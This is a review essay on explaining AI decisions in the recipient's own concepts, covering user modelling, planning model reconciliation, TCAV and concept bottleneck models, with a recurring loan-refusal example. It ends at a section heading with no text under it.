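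Harding and colleagues deal with this by making the reward depend on what the person is trying to do. In their example, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and the fire needed both the thatch and the dry weather. A neighbour deciding whether to replace his own thatched roof would learn just as much from hearing about either cause, but only hearing about the thatch would help him decide. Harding and colleagues suggest that an explainer who doesn't know what the person wants should assume the person wants to know which factors would change the outcome.

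People also draw conclusions from what an explainer leaves out. Suppose Charlie is cross with Bob for arriving late, and Bob wonders whether forgetting Charlie's birthday is also a cause. If a friend says "because you were late", Bob already knew that, but he can now infer that the birthday was not a cause, since a helpful friend would have mentioned it. An applicant who hears only about the debt will likewise conclude that nothing else mattered. The formal rule penalises such true but misleading sentences, because it scores what the person infers. But Harding and colleagues assume that the explainer knows all the causes and wants only to help, which may not be true of a bank.

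A concept that is too narrow can also mislead. If someone has trained a pigeon to peck at anything red, "it pecked because the target is scarlet" is true, but it suggests that the pigeon would ignore a crimson one. "You opened a store card in March" would have the same fault if the bank counts every kind of new account.

The theory accounts less well for the use of familiar words, because it treats two statements that mean the same thing as equally informative, even if one takes more effort to understand. "The short circuit caused the fire" is normally clearer than "the most noteworthy event of the year caused the fire". But the second version may be better for someone who knows about the event but not that it was a short circuit. This is the best case for explaining in the recipient's own concepts, since the facts stay the same and the explanation is easier to understand.

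But the rule assumes that the recipient already has every concept involved and is unsure only how they fit together. Harding and colleagues acknowledge that explanations are often most useful when they introduce something the person had never considered. The present theory does not cover such cases, including that of an applicant who has never thought of a district as having a default rate.

### What people choose to say

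Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a similar rule against people's judgments in *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication*. In their story, Alice is taking Bob to buy a snack when he asks why they are taking a certain turn. Alice first works out what Bob must believe, given that this turn surprised him and the turns he did not ask about presumably made sense to him. She then looks for the true statement that will make her present and future movements least surprising to him, with a penalty for length and a social penalty for telling him what he already knows.

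Four unusual conditions could affect the route: a street might be closed for a parade, Alice might need cash, one of the two shops might be shut, and the bank workers might be on strike. Bob could therefore hold any of 2⁴ = 16 sets of beliefs. Alice could confirm, deny or ignore each condition, which gives 3⁴ = 81 possible explanations. The researchers recruited 100 people, showed them Alice's route and Bob's question, and asked them what Alice should say.

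The full rule accounted for 88% of the variation in people's choices across 15 scenarios, compared with 51% without the social cost. People hardly ever had Alice tell Bob something he already knew, even though a few extra words would have taken her little effort. This is a problem for explanations in the recipient's own concepts, which can easily end up repeating what the recipient already knows in familiar words.

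Working out Bob's individual beliefs mattered much less. When the researchers removed that step and had Alice assume that Bob knew of nothing unusual, the rule still accounted for 86% of the variation. The step did matter in some scenarios. In one, Bob asked about a turn to the south but not about an earlier turn to the east. People preferred Alice to say that she didn't need cash, rather than that a shop was closed, apparently because Bob's silence about the earlier turn suggested that he knew about the shop.

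This result may understate the value of a user model, because Bob had no particular reason to expect a parade or a strike and the default guess about him was usually good. Loan applicants probably vary more in what they expect. The study also measured what people thought Alice should say, not whether a real Bob would have understood her better.

People consider what the recipient can do with an explanation. *Do as I explain* (Kirfel, Harding and colleagues, 2024) varied the recipient's goals and available actions across twelve conditions, and found that people tended to choose true explanations that pointed to the most useful action. By that standard, the fact about the district is more useful to an applicant who is about to move house than to one who has to stay.

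### Choosing examples for a typical person

Bayesian Teaching applies the same idea to image classifiers, using examples instead of sentences. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) start with a simulated person who updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. The method calculates what the simulated person would conclude from different small sets of images in the classifier's training data. It then shows real people a set that should lead them to expect the classifier's actual answer.

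In experiments, the selected examples helped people predict the classifier's decisions. The method could also predict which examples would help and which would make people's predictions worse. This is a useful check on the simulated person, because a poor imitation of human learning would be unlikely to predict both effects correctly.

The researchers also found that people expected the classifier to give the answer they would have given themselves, so they predicted its answers better when it was right than when it was wrong. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) extended this to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier. It proposes that people compare the map with the one they would have drawn to explain their own answer. The theory uses psychologist Roger Shepard's law that people generalise less from one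 thing to another as the two become less alike. Its numerical predictions matched what people did in a preregistered experiment.

If this is right, a user model needs to include how the recipient would decide the case, as well as which words they know.

Belief projection also weakens the case for personalisation, because it lets an explainer anticipate a common mistake without knowing anything about the individual. Bayesian Teaching does this by using one simulated person to represent everybody. A personal user model justifies its extra effort only if it works better than that single simulated person.

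### Estimating which concepts a person uses

Rong, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *I-CEE*, tried to do better by estimating each person's expertise. Their system first searches an image classifier for a set of concepts that it can use to reconstruct the classifier's answers. It then asks the person to label some images and gives each concept a weight between 0 and 1, choosing the weights that best reproduce the person's labels. Someone who sorts objects by colour and ignores shape would get high weights for the colour concepts and low weights for the shape concepts. Someone with a weight of 1 for every concept would reason much as the classifier does.

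The system then uses the weights to simulate the person. It chooses example images where seeing the classifier's reasons would most reduce the simulated person's confidence in the classifier's answer. Rong and colleagues chose this rule because psychologists have found that people learn more from correcting a mistake they were sure about.

They first tried the system on two simulated people, one who used only colour and one who used only shape. The weights came out as expected. The colour user predicted the classifier much more accurately after learning from examples chosen for them, while examples chosen for the shape user helped that colour user little. Bayesian Teaching barely distinguished between the two users.

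Rong and colleagues then compared I-CEE with Bayesian Teaching on 100 people, 50 for each method. Each person studied 20 examples and then predicted the classifier's answer for 15 new images. With road signs, I-CEE improved accuracy by 11.5% over Bayesian Teaching (p = 0.007). With birds, the two groups did about equally well overall. On the six bird images that the classifier got wrong, the I-CEE group correctly predicted its answer 46.3% of the time and the Bayesian Teaching group 40.3%.

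These figures support choosing examples to fill a known gap, at least for road signs, but they don't show that tailoring to individuals works, because the system never measured the expertise of these 100 people. The researchers first showed everyone four kinds of bird or sign as though there were only two, so that they would think like one simulated user whose gaps were already known. I-CEE then chose its examples for that user. Only the simulations compared examples chosen for one user with examples chosen for another.

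I-CEE also takes its concepts from the classifier, not from the person. The weights show how much someone uses the classifier's concepts, but they can't reveal a concept that the classifier lacks. A bank using the same approach could find that an applicant ignores the district, but not that the applicant sorts borrowers into "people who pay their bills" and "people who don't". The bank would need to know that to explain a decision in the applicant's own terms.

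### Questioning people about a robot

Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024) describe Personalized Policy Summarization (PPS), a system that questions individuals. A policy is the rule that determines what a robot does in each situation, and a summary is a set of examples of the robot following it. PPS tries to find out which policy a person thinks the robot has, then shows them the examples most likely to correct that belief.

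The system needs a list of candidate policies. In one task, a rescue robot puts out a fire, clears debris, delivers a first-aid kit and collects medicine. It could do these jobs in 4! = 24 orders, so there are 24 candidates. PPS asks the person what the robot will do in a particular situation, and picks the situation that should best distinguish the candidates. For example, a map with a fire and debris is more useful than one with only a fire, because the person's answer shows which of the two jobs they think the robot puts first.

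After every few questions, PPS finds the policy that best fits the answers and raises its estimate of how strongly the person believes in it. It then searches for the examples that would most raise the person's belief in the true policy. PPS allows for the chance that the person will misunderstand an example. Suppose a person gives the true policy a 20% chance, and an example would raise this to 60% if they understood it. If PPS estimates a 50% chance that they will understand, it calculates an expected new belief of 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%. PPS starts with a 50% chance of understanding and later replaces this with the share of questions the person has answered correctly.

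The first experiment tested whether PPS could identify what people believed. The researchers told 33 people, but not PPS, what the robot was trying to do, and asked them 12 questions about each of two tasks. In the second task, which had 32 candidate policies, a robot drove to one of several doors.

| Result for 33 people | Rescue task | Navigation task |
|---|---|---|
| PPS found the exact policy | 12 | 2 |
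| PPS found a very similar policy | 7 | 12 |
| PPS found neither | 14 | 19 |

Finding two exact matches in the navigation task is hardly better than chance, because picking one of the 32 policies at random would be right for about one person in 33. The similar policies agreed with the right one in about 96% of situations, so those errors may matter little in practice. PPS may not have caused some of the other misses, because people did not always believe what the researchers told them. On average, their answers agreed with the description on 9.09 of the 12 rescue questions but only 5.97 of the 12 navigation questions. This also suggests that telling people a robot's aim was not enough for them to predict its movements.

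A second experiment tested whether the personalised examples helped. Thirty students learned one policy from the same six examples. The researchers then told them that a software update might have changed the robot's behaviour. Each student saw six examples of the new policy and answered questions halfway through. PPS used the answers to choose examples for 15 of the students and ignored the other students' answers.

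The students then had to rank the robot's objectives by priority and leave out some false ones. The PPS group scored 86.15% on the navigation task, compared with 70.77% for the others, and 88.46% on the rescue task, compared with 76.92%. The PPS group also predicted single actions better, though the difference was less clear.

This is the best evidence here for the second premise, since both groups saw the same number of examples in the same form and both answered questions. But 15 students per group is a small sample, and all of them had just learned the same earlier policy, so PPS could predict their mistakes fairly well. The system also changed only which facts people saw, not the concepts used to describe them, because the explanations were animations of a robot and contained no vocabulary to adapt.

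### Asking, testing, observing and guessing

The simplest way to learn what someone believes is to ask. Qian and colleagues considered this for PPS but rejected it, because people often didn't know enough about the robot to put their beliefs into words, and their answers were hard to turn into a policy. Asking works better for finding the contrast class. A bank could ask "What did you expect to happen?" and quickly learn whether the applicant was thinking of a neighbour.

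A test shows what applicants believe without asking them to put it into words. The bank might describe someone with no debts, several new accounts and a home in the applicant's district, and ask whether that person would get a loan. The model would reject that person, so an applicant who says yes doesn't know how much the new accounts and the district matter, even if they know the term "default rate".

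The drawback is that tests take time. I-CEE needs people to label images before it can explain anything, and Rong and colleagues leave open how few labels would be enough. People may tolerate some testing, however. Of the 30 students in the PPS study, 16 said they would ideally spend a quarter of their time on questions and the rest on explanations, and another eight preferred an equal split.

An explainer can also learn about listeners from what they do anyway. Chandra and colleagues built a tool that helps programmers with surprising results in JavaScript, such as getting an empty piece of text from adding two empty lists. The tool represents each common misconception as a faulty version of the language. When a programmer asks about a result, the tool looks for a faulty version that would have given a different result, assumes the programmer has that misconception, and corrects it. The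 programmer doesn't have to answer any questions, but the tool can recognise only the kinds of misconception its designers have provided for.

A language model can guess from conversation what a listener knows, so it does not need such a list. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that keeps a written record of what each person knows about it. After each explanation, a language model lists what the person has presumably learned, such as "the robot cannot reach all objects on the table". When the person asks another question, the system looks up related entries and estimates whether the person still remembers them, using the forgetting curve P = *e*^(−λ*t*), where *t* is the time since the explanation and λ is the speed of forgetting. If λ were 0.1 per day, the chance of remembering would be about 50% after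 a week and 5% after a month.

The robot then shortens its explanation. If it has already told someone why it mistook an orange for an apple, it can say that it mistook a lemon for a peach for the same reasons. The researchers tested this on simulated conversations, where the robot could shorten explanations only for people who had the relevant knowledge. But the record contains what the robot told people, which may differ from what they understood. Some of Kieras and Bovair's participants passed their quiz and still misunderstood the control panel. A robot that assumed they had understood would leave out the explanation they needed.

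Language models also tend to overestimate people's understanding. In *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked 99 people questions about the notes hospitals give patients going home. They then told four language models to answer as a person of a certain age, sex, education and so on. Some questions were about information in the notes, such as the diagnosis, and others were about how clear or difficult the notes were.

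On the questions about clarity and difficulty, the models' most common answer for less educated readers was 1.13 to 1.63 steps away from the readers' own most common answer, where the largest possible distance was 4. Two random halves of the readers differed by only 0.38 steps. The models came closer on the questions about information, with errors of 0.66 to 0.91 steps, compared with 0.44 between the two halves. They also chose "I don't know" less often than people did. A follow-up used a long and difficult set of notes and five options, ordered from most to least positive. About 23% of people's ratings fell in the third or fourth option, but the two models in that test chose only the first two.

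All four models were slightly better at matching readers with more education on the questions about information. This may not mean much, because the differences were between 0.03 and 0.19 steps, and for two of the models they reversed when the researchers compared all the answers instead of only the most common one.

The study tested guesses based on demographic labels, and a model that had talked with someone would have more information about them. Newer models may also do better, since the two OpenAI models it tested dated from April and December 2025. But an explainer that overestimates what people know will leave out things they need, and people who don't realise something is missing are unlikely to ask for it.

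### What a user model records

A more accurate user model usually requires more information about the person. Spillner and colleagues propose a user model for household robots that would cover earlier interactions, physical and cognitive abilities, emotional states such as stress or sadness, personality, preferences and other people in the home. Gebellí and colleagues need to recognise the same person weeks later to find the right record, and they assume that a separate system will do this while protecting privacy.

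Testing a person's understanding can be less intrusive than profiling them. PPS needs only a person's answers about a robot, and it could delete them at the end of the session. A bank could similarly ask an applicant two or three questions about imaginary borrowers without building a profile of their education or mood.

However, even a small record can be sensitive. If a bank knows that an applicant has never heard of district default rates, it knows to explain them, but it also knows that it could leave them out without the applicant noticing.

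## How a system's reasons are translated into a person's concepts

The third premise is that an explainer can state a system's real reasons in concepts the recipient already holds. Researchers in AI planning, where a program chooses a series of actions to reach a goal, compare the program's model of the task with the person's and correct the differences. Researchers who study neural networks look for human concepts inside a network or build networks that must use them. The planning research defines a good explanation more exactly, but it initially assumed that the person and the program share a vocabulary.

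### Correcting a person's picture of a task

Fetch is a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. To move a block, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, drives, and puts the block down. Someone who doesn't know about the balance problem expects it only to pick up the block, drive, and put the block down, and can't see why it tucks in its arm. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) use this example to introduce their method in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They criticize most earlier planners for explaining a plan only in terms of the planner's own model, and call this kind of explanation a soliloquy.

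A model here lists what each action requires, what it changes and what it costs, along with the starting situation and the goal. The system has its own model and an estimate of the person's. The textbook *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes the second as the person's estimate of the robot's model, so it is close to what psychologists call a mental model. In Fetch's case, the person is missing three facts:

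- Driving requires a tucked arm.
- Driving requires a lowered torso.
- Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso.

The robot could recite all three. Model reconciliation instead searches for the smallest set of corrections after which the robot's plan is also the best plan in the person's model. If π is the plan and M′ is the person's model after the corrections, the condition is:

*cost of π in M′ = cost of the cheapest plan that reaches the goal in M′*

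Each correction must also agree with the robot's own model. Without that rule, a system could use the same search to find a convincing falsehood.

Suppose all actions count equally, so the best plan is the one with the fewest actions. The robot's plan has four actions, but before any explanation, the shortest plan in the person's model has three. If the person learns that driving requires a tucked arm, the shortest plan in their model also has four actions, and the condition holds. Learning only that driving requires a lowered torso would not help. The person would expect the robot to crouch and, not knowing that tucking the arm lowers the torso, would think the robot's actual plan must fail.

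However, if the person later learns that driving requires a lowered torso, the one-fact explanation will no longer be enough, and the plan will again look wrong to them. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if learning about any remaining differences between the models cannot undo it. For Fetch, a monotonic explanation needs two facts, such as that driving requires a tucked arm and that tucking the arm lowers the torso. This explanation is safer but gives the person more to take in.

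Several explanations can be equally small. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, notes that people value some of them more than others even when they are equivalent in theory. The choice among them could therefore be personalised. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that their search could penalise some corrections more than others, so a designer could set a higher penalty for those that use unfamiliar terms.

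Looking for the smallest correction can also mislead people. Suppose the loan applicant knows the starting score and the pass mark but not the penalties, and so expects approval at +1.0. Adding the debt penalty lowers the total to −0.2, a refusal. Neither of the other two penalties is enough alone, since they would leave the total at +0.1 and +0.4. The smallest explanation is therefore the debt, or "you owe too much for what you earn". It is also monotonic, because the other penalties only lower the score further. The applicant now agrees that the score leads to a refusal, but still wrongly expects approval after paying off the debt.

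Reconciliation corrects a person's model only as far as their question requires. If the applicant asks why paying off the debt would not be enough, the smallest explanation includes both of the other penalties. The method gives the right answer in this case, but only to applicants who know to ask that question.

The 2017 experiments measured how quickly the algorithms found explanations for standard planning problems and did not involve people. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites later studies in which people saw planning problems on a map, understood explanations of this kind and thought them necessary. The theory assumes that the person can work out the best plan as well as the planner can, which may be unrealistic for someone already confused by the plan.

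### When the system is unsure what the person believes

A system seldom has an accurate model of a person's beliefs. It can keep several possible models and find an explanation that works for all of them. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) instead trains a stand-in for the person's mental model and uses it to predict how an explanation will affect them.

*On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2024) presents a probabilistic framework in which an explanation has two parts, the statements the system adds and the beliefs the person should give up. The added statements must make the decision more probable to the person, and giving up the old beliefs must make those statements more probable.

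Their worked example uses letters, but it fits the loan case. Suppose an applicant has never missed a payment and is fairly sure that banks don't penalise such people for debt. The bank says that it deducted 1.2 points for debt and that this is enough for a refusal. If the applicant accepted both statements, the probability they give to a refusal would rise from 50% to 100%. But because of their belief about careful payers, they think there is only a 9% chance that both statements are true. Without that belief, they would put the chance at 50%. The bank should therefore add that a perfect payment record does not cancel the debt penalty.

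*PLEASE*, an earlier paper by Vasileiou and Yeoh (2023), describes a system that requires less information about the person. They reasoned that a system that records only the beliefs it can confidently attribute to someone will usually record very few, and so will explain far too much. Their system needs only a list of terms the person knows, plus any beliefs it can confidently attribute to them. It first finds an ordinary explanation and then removes unfamiliar terms by a logical operation called forgetting.

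Take an applicant with no debts, whose total is −0.5, and who has never met the term "default rate". The full explanation has four statements:

1. You have opened several accounts lately.
2. Many borrowers in your district fail to repay.
3. If many borrowers in your district fail to repay, your district has a high default rate.
4. If you have opened several accounts lately and your district has a high default rate, the bank refuses you.

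Forgetting "default rate" combines the third and fourth statements into one: "If you have opened several accounts lately and many borrowers in your district fail to repay, the bank refuses you." The refusal still follows, and the applicant knows every term. This is the kind of translation the third premise requires, and it loses nothing important.

The translation works because the applicant has another way to think about the district. Otherwise, the system could forget the district altogether and say, "You have opened several accounts lately, and because of that the bank refuses you." The refusal would still follow logically, since the district's record is a fixed fact about this applicant. But forgetting can leave out something the conclusion depends on. Without the district penalty, the total would be +0.1, an approval, and the applicant would have no way of knowing that.

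Removing unfamiliar terms from an explanation, if taken to the extreme, leaves only "the bank refused you because the bank refused you". To avoid this, Vasileiou and Yeoh's program stops removing terms once the explanation is shorter than a set limit, so some unfamiliar terms may remain.

The researchers tested the idea on 120 people who supervised an imaginary robot on a grid. They replaced some of the words in the robot's explanations with Greek letters and told people the meaning of one, two or three of them. Half of each group received a personalised explanation, which used only the letters they knew, and the other half received the default one. On a scale of 1 to 5 for how much the explanation helped them understand, people who knew two letters rated the personalised version 4.45 and the default 2.60. Among people who knew three letters, the gap narrowed to 3.60 against 2.70, and only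 three of the seven questions showed a significant difference. These ratings measure how well people felt they understood, and it is unsurprising that people prefer an explanation without letters that mean nothing to them.

Language models make it easier to match a person's words to a system's. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes an explainer built for a robot arm on a wheelchair. When a person asks why the arm can't grasp the "greenish cup", a language model matches the phrase to the robot's entry for a green mug. It then checks whether the robot knows such an object, could grasp it, and has currently detected one, and whether something else has to happen first. Here the robot has not detected the mug, so the explainer tells the person that. The person can also correct the robot, for example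 by saying that a drawer it has recorded as open is closed.

This system needs no formal model of the person, but Besch and colleagues assume that the robot's internal labels correspond to English words, as "mug_green" does and a label like "object_blob" would not. Vasileiou and colleagues also list a shared language among their assumptions. All these methods can tell a person something new about a concept such as debts or mugs, but only if the system already has an entry for it.

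### When there is no shared vocabulary

Many systems don't represent their task in concepts a person would recognize. A neural network that plays a video game, for example, may store the game as numbers that mean nothing to the player, which is a clear case of vocabulary mismatch. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) leave the system's internal model unchanged and build a small second model of the relevant part of the task, using concepts that people have named.

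They demonstrate it on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a character climbs around a room to reach a key. The system's plan is to jump over a skull on the lowest level. A person asks why the character doesn't simply walk left. The system's internal model shows that walking left fails, but not in terms the person could use. The method then works as follows:

1. People name concepts that might matter, such as "on a ladder", "holding the key" and "skull on the left". For each one, a classifier learns from examples to detect whether it is present in a state of the game. The system also adds the opposite of every concept, such as "no skull on the left".
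2. The system lists all the concepts that are absent from the state in which walking left failed. Any of them could be a requirement that the character did not meet.
3. It makes random moves to reach other states near the two routes and tries walking left in each.
4. Whenever walking left works, the system crosses off every listed concept that is absent from that state, because the action can evidently do without it.
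5. A concept that is still on the list becomes the explanation: walking left failed because it requires that there be no skull on the left.

Suppose the list starts with "on a ladder", "holding the key" and "no skull on the left". If the character can walk left along an empty platform without the key, that rules out the first two and leaves the third.

If nobody had named the skull, the list would be empty, indicating that the vocabulary was insufficient to explain the failure. This is the method's most useful feature, because the system can then request more concepts instead of offering the nearest familiar one. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest highlighting the relevant part of the screen and asking the person to describe it.

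A wrong concept can also survive by coincidence, so the method estimates the chance that the surviving one is a real requirement, based partly on how common it is. Suppose a concept starts with a 50% chance of being required and is then found in one state where the action works. If the concept is present in only 10% of all states, the chance rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 91%. If it is present in 99% of states, the chance stays at about 50%, since the concept would very likely be there even if it weren't required.

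In the game, the researchers tested four failed alternatives, and each time the method eliminated every concept except the right one. But for the three alternatives on the first screen, it gave the right concept an average probability of only about 50%, because the right concepts were present almost everywhere.

The method can also explain why an alternative costs too much. In a version of the game in which the character can attack the skull, the system's plan costs 20 in total, while attacking when the skull is on the left costs at least 500. Such a minimum is the lowest cost the system has seen for that action in states where the concept is present.

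These explanations have some probability of correctly stating why the alternative would fail or cost more in the system's model of the game. They don't describe how the system chose to jump. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that a system might reason incorrectly from its own model, which could lead people to trust it more than it deserves.

### Concept explanations against saliency maps

The same researchers tested whether such explanations help people, this time with a version of the puzzle game Sokoban. Players had to turn on a switch before pushing a box to a target, but the instructions did not mention the switch. Everyone learned five concepts and took a quiz on them before playing. Anyone who pushed the box with the switch off had to start again and saw an explanation. One group read which concept was missing, while the other saw a saliency map made from an AI player, with the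 switch in the highlighted area.

| Explanation | People | Average time to finish | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing concept | 23 | 44 seconds | 36 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134 seconds | 53 |

Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.021 for time and p = 0.038 for steps). The researchers excluded 12 of the original 60 people for not reporting that they had looked at the explanation, which left 48.

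Finishing a puzzle is better evidence of understanding than a rating, but it shows that people understood the puzzle rather than the AI. Nobody had to predict what an AI player would do. The two groups also received different information. The map showed people where to look but not what was wrong there, while the concept explanation stated what the game required. People might have done just as well with an equally direct sentence in somebody else's words.

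The concepts came from six other graduate students, not from the players themselves. These students had tried a version of the game and described what seemed relevant to them. The researchers kept 18 of the resulting 25 concepts, based on how often they appeared in the game. The study is therefore better evidence for giving people a clear rule in ordinary terms than for tailoring the terms to each person.

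### Finding a person's concept inside a network

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which lets a person define a concept by giving examples. It can measure, for instance, how much stripes matter to an image classifier that recognises zebras. The classifier does not have to be retrained or to have been built with stripes in mind.

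The person collects pictures of striped things and random pictures. At every layer, the network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called its activations. A simple classifier finds the boundary that best separates the activations of the striped pictures from those of the random pictures. The concept activation vector, *v*, is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards "striped".

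The next step is to see whether moving in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". For a picture *x*, the sensitivity is:

*S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v*

Here *f(x)* is the picture's activations, *h* is the "zebra" score that the network calculates from them, and ∇*h* lists how fast the score rises as each activation increases. In a layer with only two activations, ∇*h* might be (2, −1) and *v* might be (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity would be 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = +0.4, so making the picture slightly more "striped" would raise the score. The TCAV score for the whole class is the share of zebra pictures for which this is positive:

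*TCAV = number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0 / number of zebra pictures*

If stripes raise the score for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8.

Any collection of pictures, even a random one, will produce some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison. They keep the concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This test removed the concept "dotted", which had a high score for zebras in one layer of a well-known network.

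To check the method against a known answer, TCAV's developers trained networks on pictures with captions, some of them wrong, and then removed the captions to see how much each network had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. When 50 people used saliency maps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. These people didn't see the TCAV scores, so the experiment shows that the scores were accurate but doesn't test whether people understand them.

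TCAV helps with the third premise because the person's own examples define the concept. If a bank used a neural network, an applicant could sort imaginary files into "people who pay their bills" and "people who don't", and the bank could measure how much that distinction affects refusals. In one test by Kim and colleagues, about 30 pictures per concept were enough to show that a network associated dumbbells with the arms that lift them.

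The examples may contain more than the person intended. When the researchers used pictures of chief executives to define "CEO" and then looked for the most similar pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes. "People who pay their bills" could similarly come to mean "people with high incomes" if everyone in the applicant's examples also had a high income.

A TCAV score also describes a class of decisions. The applicant could learn from it that recent accounts usually make refusals more likely, but not whether they did so in this case. The score is therefore more useful to people who need to understand the system in general. The researchers also applied TCAV to a model that grades eye damage from diabetes and showed a doctor the results. The model's "mild" grade was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade, and the model often graded mild cases as moderate.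 The doctor said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight.

### Building a system around concepts

With TCAV, the network may turn out not to use the person's concept at all. A concept bottleneck model avoids this by making the network use a chosen set of concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divide the prediction into two stages:

*ĉ = g(x)*, then *ŷ = f(ĉ)*

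The first stage, *g*, turns an input *x*, such as a knee x-ray, into scores for concepts such as "bone spurs" and "narrow joint space". The second stage, *f*, predicts how severe the arthritis is from those scores alone, so the whole model is *f(g(x))*.

A doctor can therefore change a concept and get a new prediction. If the model has marked a smudge on the x-ray as a bone spur, the doctor can correct this. The doctor can also check whether the model would still have predicted severe arthritis without the narrow joint space. The loan applicant could not answer this kind of counterfactual question from one sentence. Koh and colleagues stress that the doctor's answer is about the model, not about what would happen to the knee.

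"Concept Bottleneck Models" tests models that first predict concepts from an image, then predict the answer from those concepts. It compares three ways to train the two stages: separately, with the second trained on the output of the first, or together, balancing accurate concepts against accurate predictions. On knee x-rays, graded from 0 to 3, the typical error was between 0.42 and 0.44 for all three, and 0.44 for an ordinary network without the concept stage. On photographs of 200 bird species, the concept models were wrong 20% to 24% of the time and the ordinary network 17.5%. Using concepts therefore lowered accuracy on birds but not on knees, where doctors already define the grades by signs such as bone spurs.

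Correcting two concepts per x-ray reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The corrections came from the dataset's labels, so the improvement is an estimate of what a doctor might achieve. When the researchers gave the concepts too little weight during training, correcting them made the predictions slightly worse, so the model's "bone spur" score no longer quite matched what a radiologist means by the term. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found more serious failures, in which concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image.

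Building concepts into a network worked better than looking for them afterwards. When Koh and colleagues tried to read x-ray concepts from an ordinary network, the average correlation with radiologists' scores was 0.72, compared with 0.84 for a bottleneck model, which had the concepts built in.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and Marconato, 2026) reports two studies with 705 people in total. The models improved joint performance only if people found the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts, and actively worked with the model. The need for easily identified concepts supports using familiar ones. Bogani and colleagues also warn that people may lose trust in a model that detects concepts inaccurately.

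### What language models have changed

The original bottleneck models need people to label the concepts in every training example. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a later version, from 2023, in which a language model proposes concepts and a filter removes the unsuitable ones. CLIP, a model that measures how well a phrase matches a picture, then helps to score each image for each concept. A final layer makes the prediction from a small number of these scores.

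Recent work is mostly about the quality of such lists. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes a measure of how relevant a set of concepts is to the images and to the classes the model must tell apart. A poor list is risky because the scores can carry information unrelated to the named concepts, and the final layer may rely on that instead.

*AnyBottle* (2026) chooses concepts by comparing the bottleneck model with an existing network that nobody can interpret. It looks for the inputs on which the two disagree most, then adds concepts for what the existing network uses on those inputs and the bottleneck model lacks. It also uses fewer concepts for easy inputs than for hard ones, which could make the explanations shorter. The method needs no human labels, which makes it cheaper and should keep the concepts close to what the network uses, but there is no particular reason to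 expect a given person to know them.

*ReCoG* (2026) starts from the individual's concepts. It helps models that handle both images and text to recognise a user's personal concepts, such as one of several similar-looking products, from a few examples. For each pair of concepts that the model might confuse, the system records what distinguishes them. Explaining a decision in a person's own concepts takes more than recognition, because a bank's system could learn to recognise the people an applicant calls "careful with money" without that category influencing its decisions.

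### Whose concepts the methods use

Although much of this work aims to explain systems in people's own terms, the concepts have usually come from somebody other than the recipient.

| Method | Source of the concepts in the published work |
|---|---|
| Model reconciliation (Chakraborti and colleagues) | Researchers, who wrote both models in the same formal language |
| Forgetting unfamiliar terms (Vasileiou and Yeoh) | Researchers, who taught participants the terms |
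| Sampling and elimination (Sreedharan and colleagues) | Researchers for Montezuma's Revenge, other students for Sokoban |
| TCAV (Kim and colleagues) | Image datasets and a search engine, and doctors' diagnostic signs for the eye model |
| Concept bottleneck (Koh and colleagues) | Radiologists for knees, a public dataset for birds |
| Bottleneck without human labels | A language model, or a search for concepts that match an existing network |

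Explaining a decision in an expert's concepts is reasonable if the recipient is also an expert. A radiologist who reads "joint space narrowing" is getting an explanation in their own concepts, even though a different radiologist labelled the x-rays, but a patient who reads the same phrase is not.

Collecting concepts from each recipient would be a lot of work. For Montezuma's Revenge, Sreedharan and colleagues used about 600 positive examples of each concept and twice as many negative ones. Scripts could produce these from the game's memory, but players would not supply that many by hand. The researchers suggest building a shared database of common concepts for each kind of task.

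In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) think this is enough for everyday words, because people mostly agree on what they mean. For specialised subjects, they recommend collecting examples from whoever specified the concept, so that the system's version matches that person's. They call the wider task vocabulary reconciliation, which includes adding words to the system's list, teaching people new ones, and finding cases where both sides use the same word differently, as the applicant and the bank do with "too much".

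The methods also differ in whether personalising the concepts can change the decision. A bank could use TCAV with different concepts for every applicant without changing its model. A bottleneck model uses its concepts to decide, so if the bank built one from each applicant's own concepts, two people with identical finances could get different answers because they think about money differently. A bank that must treat like cases alike would therefore need a bottleneck model with the same concepts for everyone, and would still have to translate them for applicants who don't share them.

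## When a person's concepts do not fit the model's reasons

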